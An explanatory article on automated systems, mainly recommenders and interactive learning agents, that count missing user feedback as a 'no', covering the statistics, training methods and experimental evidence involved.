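# Automated systems that treat missing feedback as negative feedback

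## What does it mean to read missing feedback as negative?

An automated system reads missing feedback as negative when it shows a person something, or does something for them, and records a "no" if they don't respond. This is common in machine learning, including in recommender systems, notification systems, and some of the language models that companies adjust using their users' reactions. It spares designers from having to ask people questions, and it is often roughly right because people ignore what they don't want, though they also ignore things they like. If the system then shows items marked "no" less often, it gathers less evidence about the ones it may have misjudged.

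The most familiar case is the recommender, the software that picks which videos, songs, products or posts a person sees. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design. A model trained on past behaviour gives each user-item pair a score that estimates how likely the user is to click, buy or watch. The system then shows the user the highest-scoring items. In matrix factorization, one influential family of models, each user u and each item i has a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers, and the score is the inner product of the two lists, s(u,i) = p<sub>u</sub> · q<sub>i</sub>. Training adjusts these numbers until the scores fit the recorded behaviour. If designers enter the blanks in that record as zeros, one person's missing feedback on an item slightly changes the item's numbers, and therefore its score for people who have never seen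 it.

### The signals people leave

Designers sort feedback into two kinds. Explicit feedback is an opinion a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a "like" or a thumbs down. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the system infers an opinion, such as a click, a purchase or a song played to the end. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that explicit feedback is clear but scarce, since most people don't bother to rate things, while implicit feedback is plentiful but noisy. A person may click by accident or buy a present for somebody else.

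Both kinds of feedback record approval more readily than disapproval. A shop logs what people bought but not what they considered and turned down, and many apps offer a "like" button but no opposite. Such data are called positive-only because they contain signs of approval but none of disapproval. They are usually stored in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, with a 1 where the two have interacted and a 0 everywhere else. *Theoretically Sound Item Similarity Measures for Recommender Systems* (2026) describes such a table and stresses that its zeros are missing values, not dislikes. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) likewise treats a missing interaction as a lack of evidence. The field knows this distinction well, but a training procedure needs a number in every cell, and the cells for missing interactions already contain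 a 0.

Some behaviour falls between explicit feedback and no feedback. *Beyond Positive Signals* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, groups skips, half-watched videos and quick scrolling past an item as "implicit negatives", and separates them from deliberate presses of a dislike button, which are rare. Skipping a song is an act that happens at a particular time, while scrolling past a post may not be an act at all. Cheng and colleagues accept that a lack of engagement can reflect disinterest, inattention or the circumstances of the moment. Lack of engagement also makes up most of the data. In two of the study's three datasets, positive behaviour was only 7.4% and 6.3% of the total.

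Silence, then, means that the system has no recorded response from a person to something it showed or did.

### Four causes of silence

**The system never showed the item.** The person had nothing to respond to, but the table holds the same 0. University libraries have this problem with ebooks. They can count how often readers open a title but not how often anyone comes across it, so *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) argues that zero use cannot count as zero demand. An apparent lack of preference is often a lack of exposure. Exposure means that the item appeared in front of a person, whether or not the person noticed it.

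In a large catalogue, this cause is far more common than the others. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) presents eleven months of records from the streaming service Yandex.Music, covering one million users and 9.39 million tracks. That makes about 9.4 trillion possible pairs of user and track. The records contain 4.65 billion listens, so at most one pair in 2,000 has a listen. Nobody could listen to nine million tracks in eleven months, and nearly all the remaining pairs are blank because the user never came across the track. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because the system helped determine which tracks each user came across.

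**The person did not notice the item.** *Riding the Carousel* (De Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 87 people picked films from screens modelled on the Netflix home page while a device tracked their eyes. Each screen had ten rows and showed five films per row at a time, with only the top three rows visible without scrolling. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) analyses 2,375 of these screens and counts a film as examined if the person's gaze settled on it at least once for 60 milliseconds or longer. In the top row, the best place on the page, people examined the first film on 2,157 screens and the second on 1,880. Even though their task was to choose a film, they did not examine the first film on 9% of screens or the second on 21%.

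Further down the page, the causes of a missing click are harder to separate. Participants looked at the first five films of the sixth row on only 46% to 57% of screens, but some never scrolled far enough for those films to appear. A log that records only which films the page contained would label a film "shown, not clicked" whether the participant overlooked it or never scrolled to it. Eye tracking can also misjudge what a person noticed, because people can see a poster in their peripheral vision or look straight at one while thinking about something else.

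**The person noticed it and gave no signal.** In the same experiment, participants had to click on exactly one film per screen, so 149 of the 150 films went without a click, including any others that the person would happily have watched. Position affected clicks even among films that people had looked at. When people looked at the second film in a row, they clicked on it 3.9% of the time in the top row and 1.3% of the time in the sixth, although the order of the rows was random. The gap was statistically clear for two of the five film positions that Kang and colleagues compared.

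People rarely press buttons that express an opinion. In the Yandex.Music records, 2.27 billion listens, 37.8 million likes and 5.6 million dislikes came from recommendations, or about 17 likes and 2.5 dislikes for every 1,000 listens. These figures are only a rough guide to how seldom people press anything. The sample leaves out people who hardly use the service, which probably raises the rate, and a listener who has already liked a song has no reason to press the button when it plays again, which lowers it. Feedback is also missing from conversations with AI systems. A system might treat copying an answer as a sign that it was useful, but as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, a user can be satisfied with an answer without copying it.

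**The answer has not arrived yet.** Somebody may see an advertisement on Monday and buy the product on Friday. Advertisers call the purchase, or any other action the ad is meant to produce, a conversion. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the delays in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo. Of the conversions that came within twelve days of the first view of the ad, 45.6% came in the first day. A system that stopped collecting feedback after 24 hours would record the other 54.4% as negative. The real share of late conversions is somewhat higher, because the twelve-day limit excludes any that came later.

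A false negative occurs when a system records a "no" even though the person was satisfied, had not noticed the item, or had not answered yet. These causes need different fixes. Waiting longer helps with late answers, but not when a film was in a row that nobody scrolled to.

### Items A and B

A hypothetical video service has a new item, A, and an established one, B. Viewers sometimes press "like" when they are satisfied and never press anything when they are dissatisfied.

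| | New item A | Established item B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who are satisfied | 50% | 40% |
| Satisfied viewers who press "like" (response rate) | 4% | 2.5% |
| Likes divided by showings (observed rate) | 2% | 1% |

The observed rate is the product of the two lines above it: 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.02 for A, and 0.40 × 0.025 = 0.01 for B. The service has access only to this last line. The observed rates greatly understate satisfaction (2% instead of 50% for A), but they rank the items correctly. A is the better item and also gets more likes per showing, so a service that had both exact observed rates would choose A.

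It does not know them exactly, because A is new. A system is in a cold start while it has little or no data on an item or a user. The cutoff is a practical choice. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026) counts a short video as cold if it is no more than 24 hours old and has fewer than 50,000 views. B is the incumbent, the option that currently has the best estimate and so gets most of the showings.

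### Two steps and a loop

A system uses two separate rules to get from a viewer's silence to the next item it shows. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction for automated decisions in general. A prediction function produces an estimate, and a decision rule, often a simple threshold, turns the estimate into an action.

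The video service calculates a video's like rate by dividing its likes by the number of times it was shown. This calculation treats silence as disapproval, even if nobody at the company decided that it should. Every showing increases the denominator, but only a like increases the numerator, so a satisfied viewer who presses nothing lowers the rate by exactly as much as a viewer who hated the video.

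The rule that uses the number decides what to show next. This decision is a bandit problem, meaning a learning problem in which the system sees only the outcome of the option it chose. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), who learns what a machine pays only by playing it, so each option is called an arm. The simplest approach is the greedy rule, which always chooses the arm with the highest current estimate. The alternative is to explore, which means sometimes choosing an arm partly to learn about it, even if another arm looks better. Exploring may give a worse result now if the arm turns out to be bad, but it improves later choices if the arm turns out to be good.

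*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives the classic example of how the greedy rule fails. Each of two arms gives a reward of 0 or 1. The rule tries each arm once, and by bad luck the better arm gives 0 and the worse arm gives 1. The worse arm's average can later fall, but it can't reach zero because it includes one success. The better arm's average stays at zero unless the arm is tried again, so the rule never goes back to it. The paper also cites settings where the greedy rule does well, for instance when the users who arrive differ enough from one another that their variety provides the exploration.

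The damage comes from combining greedy choices with feedback on only the chosen arm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that if the system could see the reward every arm would have given in each round, the greedy rule would amount to ordinary fitting of a model to data.

Either step can fail while the other works. If only 1.5% of A's satisfied viewers in the example pressed "like", perhaps because they watch on a television where the button is awkward to reach, A's observed rate would fall to 0.75%, below B's 1%, even though A still satisfies more people. Showing each item a million times would make the measured rates more precise, but the service would still rank the items wrongly, because more data of the same kind can't correct how it interprets silence.

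Lending is the opposite case. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, so the labels on the loans it grants are accurate, but it doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Pagan and colleagues use this example, along with employers who see only the performance of the people they hired, to illustrate what they call an ML model feedback loop, in which the decision determines which data are available for the next round of training. In these cases, the missing data would correct the error if they were available.

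In a recommender the two faults usually occur together. In the original figures, A earns one like per 50 showings, so it is quite likely to get no likes in 20 showings, and those missing likes need not mean anything. A's estimated rate would then be 0/20, or zero, while B's 100 likes from 10,000 showings give 1%. The greedy rule picks B, and A's record stays at 0/20 because a video that nobody sees cannot earn a like. This is data starvation, in which a low estimate reduces an option's showings and too few data arrive to correct the estimate.

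The next model then learns from the record the last one produced. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) describes this loop in recommenders, which retrain on reactions to their own suggestions and get no reactions to items they don't suggest. The usual way of testing a recommender misses the loop because it uses stored data and doesn't update the model. The paper cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested this way. In such a test, A's record stays the same length whatever the system shows.

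## Why do designers count silence as a no?

When the only recorded feedback is positive, leaving silence out of the training data doesn't work, because a model can get a perfect score by predicting "yes" for everything. In matrix factorization, for example, it can give every user and every item the same list of numbers, a 1 followed by zeros. The inner product is then 1 for every pair, which matches every recorded purchase. The model has no errors to correct, but it can't rank the items because they are all tied.

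Star ratings avoid this problem because people give low ones as well as high ones. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, an influential 2008 paper by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, points out that systems built on ratings can ignore the blanks, while systems built on viewing or buying have to use them, because most of the evidence of dislike is probably there. A "no" is also a good guess for most blanks. The television service they studied broadcast about 17,000 different programmes in four weeks, and no household would have wanted to watch more than a small part of them.

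### From blanks to labels

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's tastes from the behaviour of many people. When the only examples are positive, researchers call it one-class collaborative filtering, a name from a 2008 paper by Pan, Zhou and colleagues. The two extreme approaches are to treat all missing entries as unknown, which leads to a model that predicts "yes" everywhere, or to treat them all as negative.

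*BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) describes a different problem with the second extreme. The system needs to rank the items a person hasn't bought yet, but training labels all of them 0. A model flexible enough to fit its training data exactly would therefore predict 0 for every one. The method works only because designers limit the model's flexibility, for instance by penalizing large parameter values. The limited model can't memorize the whole table, so it gives similar scores to people with similar histories. If many people with your tastes bought a book, the model predicts a score well above 0 for you, which is in effect an error on its training label but makes a useful recommendation.

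Most practical methods lie between the extremes and count a blank as a weak "no". Pan and colleagues gave blanks a lower weight than purchases. Hu and colleagues separated two quantities that a viewing record mixes together: whether the household seems to like a programme, and how confident the system should be about that. The label y(u,i) is 1 if household u watched any of programme i and 0 if it didn't. The confidence is c(u,i) = 1 + αr(u,i), where r is the number of times the household watched the programme and α is a constant. Training then looks for the lists of numbers that minimize

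Σ c(u,i) × (y(u,i) − p<sub>u</sub> · q<sub>i</sub>)² + λ(Σ|p<sub>u</sub>|² + Σ|q<sub>i</sub>|²)

The first sum covers every pair, including the blanks, and the last term penalises large numbers. With α = 40, a value that worked well, a programme watched once has a weight of 41 and a blank has a weight of 1.

Hu and colleagues tested this on four weeks of records from about 300,000 set-top boxes, using a logarithmic version of the confidence formula because some boxes had recorded the same programme for hundreds of hours. Each model ranked the programmes for each household. The researchers then checked where the programmes that the household newly watched in the following week stood in that ranking, with 0% as the top and 50% as the result of random guessing. These are the averages for models with 100 numbers per household and programme:

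| Method | Average position of newly watched programmes |
|---|---|
| Same list for everyone, ordered by popularity | 16.46% |
| Predict the amount of viewing, blanks as 0 | 13.40% |
| Predict 1 or 0, all pairs weighted equally | 10.49% |
| Predict 1 or 0, weighted by confidence | 8.56% |

All three of the personalized models counted blanks as zeros, so comparing them can show how much weight a blank should get but not whether it should count at all. The test also scores models on how well they predict what households watched anyway, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender's purpose is to point people to things they would otherwise have missed.

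### Comparing pairs

Rendle and colleagues avoided giving blanks a fixed value. Their method, which dates from 2009, assumes only that a person prefers an item they have chosen to one they haven't. A training example consists of a user u, a chosen item i and an unchosen item j, and the model estimates the probability that u prefers i to j as

σ(s(u,i) − s(u,j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

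Training raises the logarithm of this probability over many randomly drawn examples, again with a penalty on large numbers. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the correction is large. If the chosen item already scores 2 higher, the probability is 0.88 and the correction is about a quarter as large. Training never compares two unchosen items, so it doesn't specify which of them should rank higher.

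This method ranked items better than the weighted method on purchases from an online shop and a sample of Netflix ratings. On the Netflix sample, it did about as well with 8 numbers per user as the weighted method did with 128. The test hid one of each user's choices and checked how often the model placed it above items the user hadn't chosen, so it also counted unchosen items as worse. A single list for everyone, ordered only by popularity in the test data, put the hidden film above an unchosen one 88% of the time.

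### Sampling the blanks

In a catalogue of millions, each user leaves too many items without feedback to compare them all, so large systems use a sample. This method, called negative sampling, is common in two-tower models, which many services use to search their catalogues. One neural network (a "tower") turns data about a user into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for an item. As in matrix factorization, the score is the inner product of the two lists. The service can calculate the item lists in advance and quickly look up those that best match a user.

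These models usually train on batches of recorded positives, such as a thousand clicks by different people. For each person, the item they clicked is the positive and the items that other people in the batch clicked serve as negatives. The loss for user u and clicked item i is

−log(e<sup>s(u,i)</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s(u,j)</sup>)

where j runs over all the items in the batch. It falls when the clicked item's score rises relative to the others. This saves computation, but popular items turn up in more batches and so serve as negatives more often. Designers often correct for this by subtracting the logarithm of an item's sampling frequency from its score during training. Some also add negatives drawn at random from the whole catalogue.

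Random negatives are rarely wrong. If a person would enjoy 1% of the catalogue, they would enjoy about one in a hundred items picked at random as negatives. But these items also teach the model little, because it soon learns to tell a jazz fan's favourites from tractor repair videos. Designers therefore often look for "hard" negatives, which are unchosen items that the model scores highly. These teach it finer distinctions, but the person is also more likely to have liked them.

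### Does a low guess improve recommendations?

Researchers can use star ratings to compare a model that ignores blanks with one that counts them as negative. Harald Steck, then at Bell Labs, did this in *Training and Testing of Recommender Systems on Data Missing not at Random* (2010). He measured the hit rate, which is the share of a person's five-star films that the system places among its top recommendations. In a patent application for the method, *Recommender System with Training Function Based on Non-Random Missing Data* (2012), Steck puts the improvement from counting blanks at about 40% to 50%.

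*A Generalized Probabilistic Framework and its Variants for Training Top-k Recommender Systems* (Steck and Xin, 2010) treated missing ratings as mildly negative. It replaced each one with 2 stars out of 5, as Steck had done earlier, and tried weights of 0.005 and lower, compared with 1 for a real rating. Netflix users had rated about 1% of the possible user-movie pairs, so there were roughly 99 missing ratings for every real one. At a weight of 0.005, those 99 together count about half as much as the one real rating.

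Steck's hit rates are reliable only if five-star ratings are missing at random and lower ratings are missing more often. Steck and Xin couldn't check this without everybody's opinion of every film, so they repeated the test under other assumptions, such as that people are more likely to rate a favourite film if it is popular. Giving the blanks a small positive weight still beat ignoring them in every case, though by less as the assumed effect of popularity grew. A model that filled the blanks with zeros at full weight did well under Steck's original assumption but poorly when popularity had a strong effect. Steck and Xin take this as a sign that the model tends to recommend popular films.

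People may like the items they leave unrated less than the ones they rate. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports data collected in 2006 from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Participants rated ten songs that the researchers had picked at random from a set of 1,000. The 5,400 participants in the main analysis gave these songs four or five stars far less often than they did songs they had chosen to rate themselves. This supports guessing low ratings for unrated songs, but it doesn't show that people left songs unrated because they disliked them. Listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked and may never have heard the rest.

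The same participants reported how often they rate songs they hear. About 94% said "very often" for songs they love and 78% for songs they hate, but only 37% for songs they feel neutral about. For these listeners, silence suggested indifference more than dislike. However, they were unusually keen raters, since all of them had already rated at least ten songs, and people don't always describe their own habits accurately.

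Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, used these ratings to compare models. They trained all of them on songs that people had chosen to rate. Two of the models also estimated how the chance of a song getting a rating depends on how much the listener likes it. They learned this relationship from the data and did not assume that a blank was a "no". On the randomly picked songs, these two predicted ratings and ranked songs better than the same basic model without that estimate. On self-chosen songs, the basic model predicted ratings better and ranked songs equally well. A company that tested only on ratings its users volunteered would have had no reason to prefer the models that did better on the random songs.

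### When people seldom answer

*The Sample Complexity of Online One-Class Collaborative Filtering* (Heckel and Ramchandran, 2017) studies mathematically whether a recommendation system would learn faster if people could also give negative ratings. In its model, a user who likes a recommendation says so with probability p, the response rate, and a user who dislikes it never responds. Each user belongs to a type whose members have similar tastes. To choose recommendations for a user, the system looks for people who have approved of the same items and then recommends what those people liked.

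During the cold start, the number of recommendations the system needs per user grows roughly as 1/p², and Heckel and Ramchandran prove that no algorithm can do much better. The square makes sense because the system recognizes two similar users by the items both approved of, and if both like an item, the chance that both say so is p × p. With the 4% response rate of item A in the earlier example, 1/p² is 625, so the system needs about 625 times as many recommendations as it would if every satisfied user responded. It needs only about 25 times as many ratings, because most of those recommendations get no response. After the cold start, the share of recommendations it must use for learning grows as 1/p.

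Heckel and Ramchandran conclude that having negative ratings as well as positive ones reduces the number of ratings needed in the cold start by a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability that a satisfied user responds. But in their model, "having negative ratings" means that p = 1, so silence always means dislike. The theorem doesn't cover adding a dislike button that few people press.

The model also shows when counting silence as zero is fairly safe. The response rate is the same for everyone and for every item, so silence doesn't put any item at a disadvantage. The algorithm keeps recommending items partly to learn about them, and it can recommend an item again to somebody who didn't respond the first time. A service with uneven response rates lacks the first protection, and one with a greedy rule lacks the second.

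### Unshown items and ignored items

A "no" is only a guess when the system never showed the person the item, and it rests on how few items anyone wants. If the person did see the item, silence is at least slight evidence that they didn't like it, because someone who liked it would sometimes have responded. The strength of that evidence depends on how often satisfied people respond.

Large recommenders often need both kinds of negative because they work in two stages. A retrieval model narrows the whole catalogue to perhaps a few hundred candidates, and a ranking model then orders them. A retrieval model trained only on items that people had seen might learn which cooking videos a cook prefers, but not that the cook has no interest in tractor repair, because the service never shows them videos about it. Retrieval models therefore rely on sampled blanks, while ranking models can use items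 that people saw and passed over. Some recent work divides the passed-over items further, as Cheng and colleagues did in 2026 with their "implicit negatives".

Hu and colleagues gave every blank the same weight, mainly to save computation, and suggested that a more careful system would account for availability. A household might miss a programme because it was on an obscure channel or clashed with a favourite, and neither is good evidence of dislike. Accounting for availability requires a record of what each person could have seen, which a table of purchases doesn't contain. With such a record, designers can also reweight the data by propensity, the probability that the system showed an item or recorded a response.

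### The weakest case: new items

Most of this evidence comes from items that already had an audience. The 1,000 LaunchCast songs each had at least 500 ratings before the study, and every film in Rendle and colleagues' Netflix sample had at least ten. Hu and colleagues did look at rarely watched programmes, and their model was much less accurate on them than on popular ones.

Suppose a programme joins the television service on the last evening of the training period and nobody has watched it. It has about 300,000 blanks, just like a programme that every household had four weeks to watch and avoided. In Hu and colleagues' formula, the best list of numbers for either programme is all zeros, so both score 0 for every household. Deleting the blanks wouldn't help yet, because the penalty on large numbers would produce the same zeros. The blanks become harmful once a few households have watched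 the new programme, because blanks from households that never had a chance to watch it lower the scores that those viewings raise.

Pairwise ranking puts a new item at a greater disadvantage. An item nobody has chosen can appear in training only as the less preferred one of a pair, and each comparison moves its numbers further from those of the user involved. In a two-tower model that takes its negatives only from the batch, the item doesn't appear at all, because batches consist of items somebody clicked. If the designers add random negatives from the whole catalogue, the item appears only as a negative.

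A two-tower model can still score a new item from details such as its title, genre or creator. This helps the new item if older items with similar details have done well. But if the details include the item's age or view count, the model can learn from the missing feedback on new items to predict "no" for an item just because it is new.

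## How much does silence reveal?

Silence reveals a lot if satisfied people nearly always respond, and very little if they rarely do. Suppose that a share p of an item's viewers are satisfied, that a share r of those press "like", and that dissatisfied viewers never press anything. The silent viewers are then the satisfied ones who didn't press, p(1 − r) of the total, and all the dissatisfied ones, 1 − p of the total. These add up to 1 − pr, so the probability that a silent viewer was satisfied is

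p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Of every 1,000 people who watch item A, 500 are satisfied, and 20 of those press "like". The other 980 viewers are silent, and 480 of them (49%) are satisfied. Since 50% of all viewers are satisfied, learning that a viewer was silent lowers the chance that they were satisfied by only one percentage point. If 90% of satisfied viewers pressed "like", 550 viewers would be silent, and only 50 of them (9%) would be satisfied.

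The strength of this evidence is easier to see in odds, the probability that the viewer was satisfied divided by the probability that they weren't. Silence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, 1 − r, which is the probability of silence from a satisfied viewer divided by the probability of silence from a dissatisfied one. A ratio of 1 would mean that silence carried no information, and for item A the ratio is 0.96.

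Weak evidence can add up. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to like or dislike a whole series, and responds to each episode independently at A's rate. After 54 silent episodes, the probability that they like it falls to about 10%. But some people never press the button, and 54 silences from one of them reveal no more than the first did.

### When response rates differ

A service can still rank items by their likes if satisfied viewers respond at the same rate to every item. That may no longer hold if the service adds item C, whose creator ends the video by asking people to press "like".

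| | Item A | Item C |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who are satisfied | 50% | 40% |
| Response rate | 4% | 10% |
| Observed rate | 2% | 4% |
| Silent viewers who were satisfied | 49% | 37.5% |

C satisfies fewer people but gets twice as many likes per showing. As in the earlier example of the awkward "like" button, more data would not help. C would still get more likes per showing than A at a lower response rate, as long as more than 5% of its satisfied viewers responded, since 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02.

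The service can't detect the problem from its own records. It would observe a rate of 2% if 50% of viewers were satisfied and 4% of those responded, but also if 20% were satisfied and 10% of those responded. Thumbs-up counts for a chatbot's answers are ambiguous in the same way. To separate satisfaction from the habit of responding, the service needs another source of information, such as a survey that most of the silent viewers answer.

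### Trainers who reward and trainers who punish

If people can express disapproval as well as approval, their silence can imply either one. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) studied this in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, using a computer game in which people trained an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and ended the session when the dog seemed either to have learned the task or to be unable to learn it.

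Loftin and colleagues sorted the trainers' behaviour by whether they responded more than half the time to correct actions, and likewise to incorrect ones:

| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to an incorrect action | Training sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly rewards | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Mainly punishments | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
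| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

These counts are numbers of training sessions, although the 2014 paper describes them as numbers of participants. The longer journal version, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), corrects this and reports that a total of 105 people completed the sessions.

Silence from a trainer who mainly gives rewards suggests that the dog got it wrong, while silence from one who mainly punishes suggests that it got it right. How common each kind of trainer is depends heavily on who is recruited. Loftin and colleagues had recruited partly from dog-training forums, where many people favour treats over scolding. When they ran the game with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 151 of the 178 sessions with the dog balanced rewards and punishments, and only 25 relied mainly on rewards.

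Some people also changed strategy partway through. In 6.9% of sessions in the first volunteer study, a trainer began by mainly giving rewards and ended with a balanced strategy. One participant ignored mistakes throughout but, as the dog improved, started rewarding correct moves only at random. Silence had indicated a mistake early in that session, but it became much weaker evidence of one once correct moves also went unrewarded.

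### Working out what a trainer's silence means

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action they consider correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one they consider incorrect with probability μ⁻. The probabilities of the three possible outcomes are then:

| Outcome | If the action was correct | If the action was incorrect |
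|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

Dividing the two entries in a row gives the likelihood ratio for that outcome. For a reward it is (1 − ε)/ε, which doesn't depend on the trainer's strategy. For silence it is

[(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻] / [εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻]

With ε = 0.05, a trainer who mainly gives rewards might have μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. The ratio is then 0.14/0.86, so each silence divides the odds that the action was correct by about six. Swapping the two values gives a trainer who mainly punishes, and silence becomes equally strong evidence that the action was correct. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, the ratio is 1. The viewers of item A, who would be inactive trainers by the standards of the dog game, fit the same formula with ε = 0, μ⁺ = 0.96 and μ⁻ = 1, which gives the earlier ratio of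 0.96.

The first of the two algorithms, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), requires the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. For each of the twelve points where a rat can appear, it starts with all four directions equally likely to be correct. After each move, it multiplies each direction's probability by the chance of the trainer's response if that direction were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The dog then takes the most probable direction.

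The second, I-SABL, infers the strategy while it learns. Suppose earlier rewards have made it fairly clear that the dog should run left when a rat appears at a certain point. The algorithm can then check how often the trainer stayed silent when the dog ran left from there and how often when it didn't, and use the answer to interpret silences elsewhere. In practice it alternates between two calculations. Given its current guess about the correct actions, it works out how well each combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ explains the record. It then chooses, for each point, the action with the highest value of

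α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

and repeats both calculations until its choices stop changing. Up to a common scaling factor, α is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a reward, and β is the average logarithm of the ratio for silence, with the greatest weight on the strategies that best explain the record. A negative β counts silence against an action, and a positive β counts it in the action's favour.

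### Does reading silence help?

In their first study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two algorithms that score a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and choose the action with the highest average. One left silence out of the average and the other scored it as 0. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. The dog learned the correct action for all twelve points in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with the algorithm that ignored silence, and 19% with the one that scored it as 0.

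SABL's advantage here must have come from how it handled rewards and punishments, not from interpreting silence, because the researchers had set both μ⁺ and μ⁻ to 0.1, which made SABL ignore silence too. The second study tested whether interpreting silence helps by comparing SABL with I-SABL, and 26 of its 43 participants finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned every action correctly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. It was no faster at getting half or three-quarters of the actions right, probably because it first needs enough explicit feedback to infer the trainer's strategy. The study was small, and most of its participants had experience with dogs and mainly gave rewards, which favours an algorithm that learns from silence.

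Simulations give an idea of the cost of a wrong assumption. In a harder task, Loftin and colleagues had simulated trainers teach an agent to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding certain obstacles. The table gives the average number of steps before the algorithm identified the right behaviour:

| Simulated trainer | SABL, assuming balanced | SABL, assuming mainly rewards | SABL, assuming mainly punishments | I-SABL |
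|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 47 | 67 | 66 | 44 |
| Mainly rewards | 153 | 65 | Usually failed | 69 |
| Mainly punishments | 191 | Usually failed | 51 | 76 |

Ignoring silence, as the "balanced" version does, slowed learning, but interpreting it as the opposite of what the trainer meant usually prevented learning. I-SABL always performed nearly as well as the version that was given the trainer's strategy. However, the simulated trainers followed the model's assumptions exactly, while real trainers change their minds and press buttons late.

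A video service would find it harder to copy this method. The dog faces the same twelve situations repeatedly with one trainer, who has a single correct answer for each. A viewer usually sees a video once, and the service may not know whether they were paying attention.

### The starting odds matter too

A system that can't work out what silence means has to choose a default, and the best default depends partly on how good its actions already are. For *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 people to judge recorded moves from the video game Pac-Man as correct or bad. On average, they stayed silent for 30% of the moves. A program learning the game from these judgements learned best when it counted silence as "good". This was true even for judgements by people who had been told that Pac-Man would take their silence to mean it could have done better.

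One explanation is that people stay silent when things are going well. Cederborg and colleagues found another by labelling every recorded move "good" without asking anybody. The program learned better from those labels than when every move was labelled "bad", because the recorded moves were better than random ones. If most moves are good, a move that got no feedback probably is too, even if the silence itself is uninformative. Similarly, "no" is a good guess for most blanks in a large catalogue, because most of the answers would be "no".

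### Silence as "carry on"

Scoring silence as zero is ambiguous. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) that a zero suggests keeping the action because it is better than −1, but also suggests trying another because it is worse than +1. An algorithm that averages its scores can also unlearn what it was taught. If an action earns one reward of +1 and then nine silences, its average falls to 0.1, even if the trainer stopped responding because the lesson was over.

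MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, avoid this with an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour, which researchers call the advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the expected result if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the expected result if it behaves as usual throughout. When the learner takes a better action than usual, the advantage, Q − V, is positive and the trainer should praise it. Once the learner always takes that action, Q and V are equal and the advantage is zero, so a trainer who praises improvement would fall silent when the learner has mastered the action. COACH changes its behaviour in proportion to the feedback, so zero feedback leaves its behaviour unchanged.

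To test whether people judge actions this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog behaved acceptably, and people rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. Their ratings depended on how the dog had behaved earlier. The average was +9.8 from people who had seen it behave badly and −10.8 from people who had seen it behave well.

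Ratings from the group whose dog had behaved acceptably all along fit the theory less well. The dog's behaviour hadn't changed, so the advantage was zero, yet the average rating was −18.3. These people may have been annoyed that the dog, whose moves were fixed in advance, had ignored two rounds of their feedback. The experiment supports the idea that feedback is relative, but it required a rating after every step, so it doesn't test what people mean when they don't respond.

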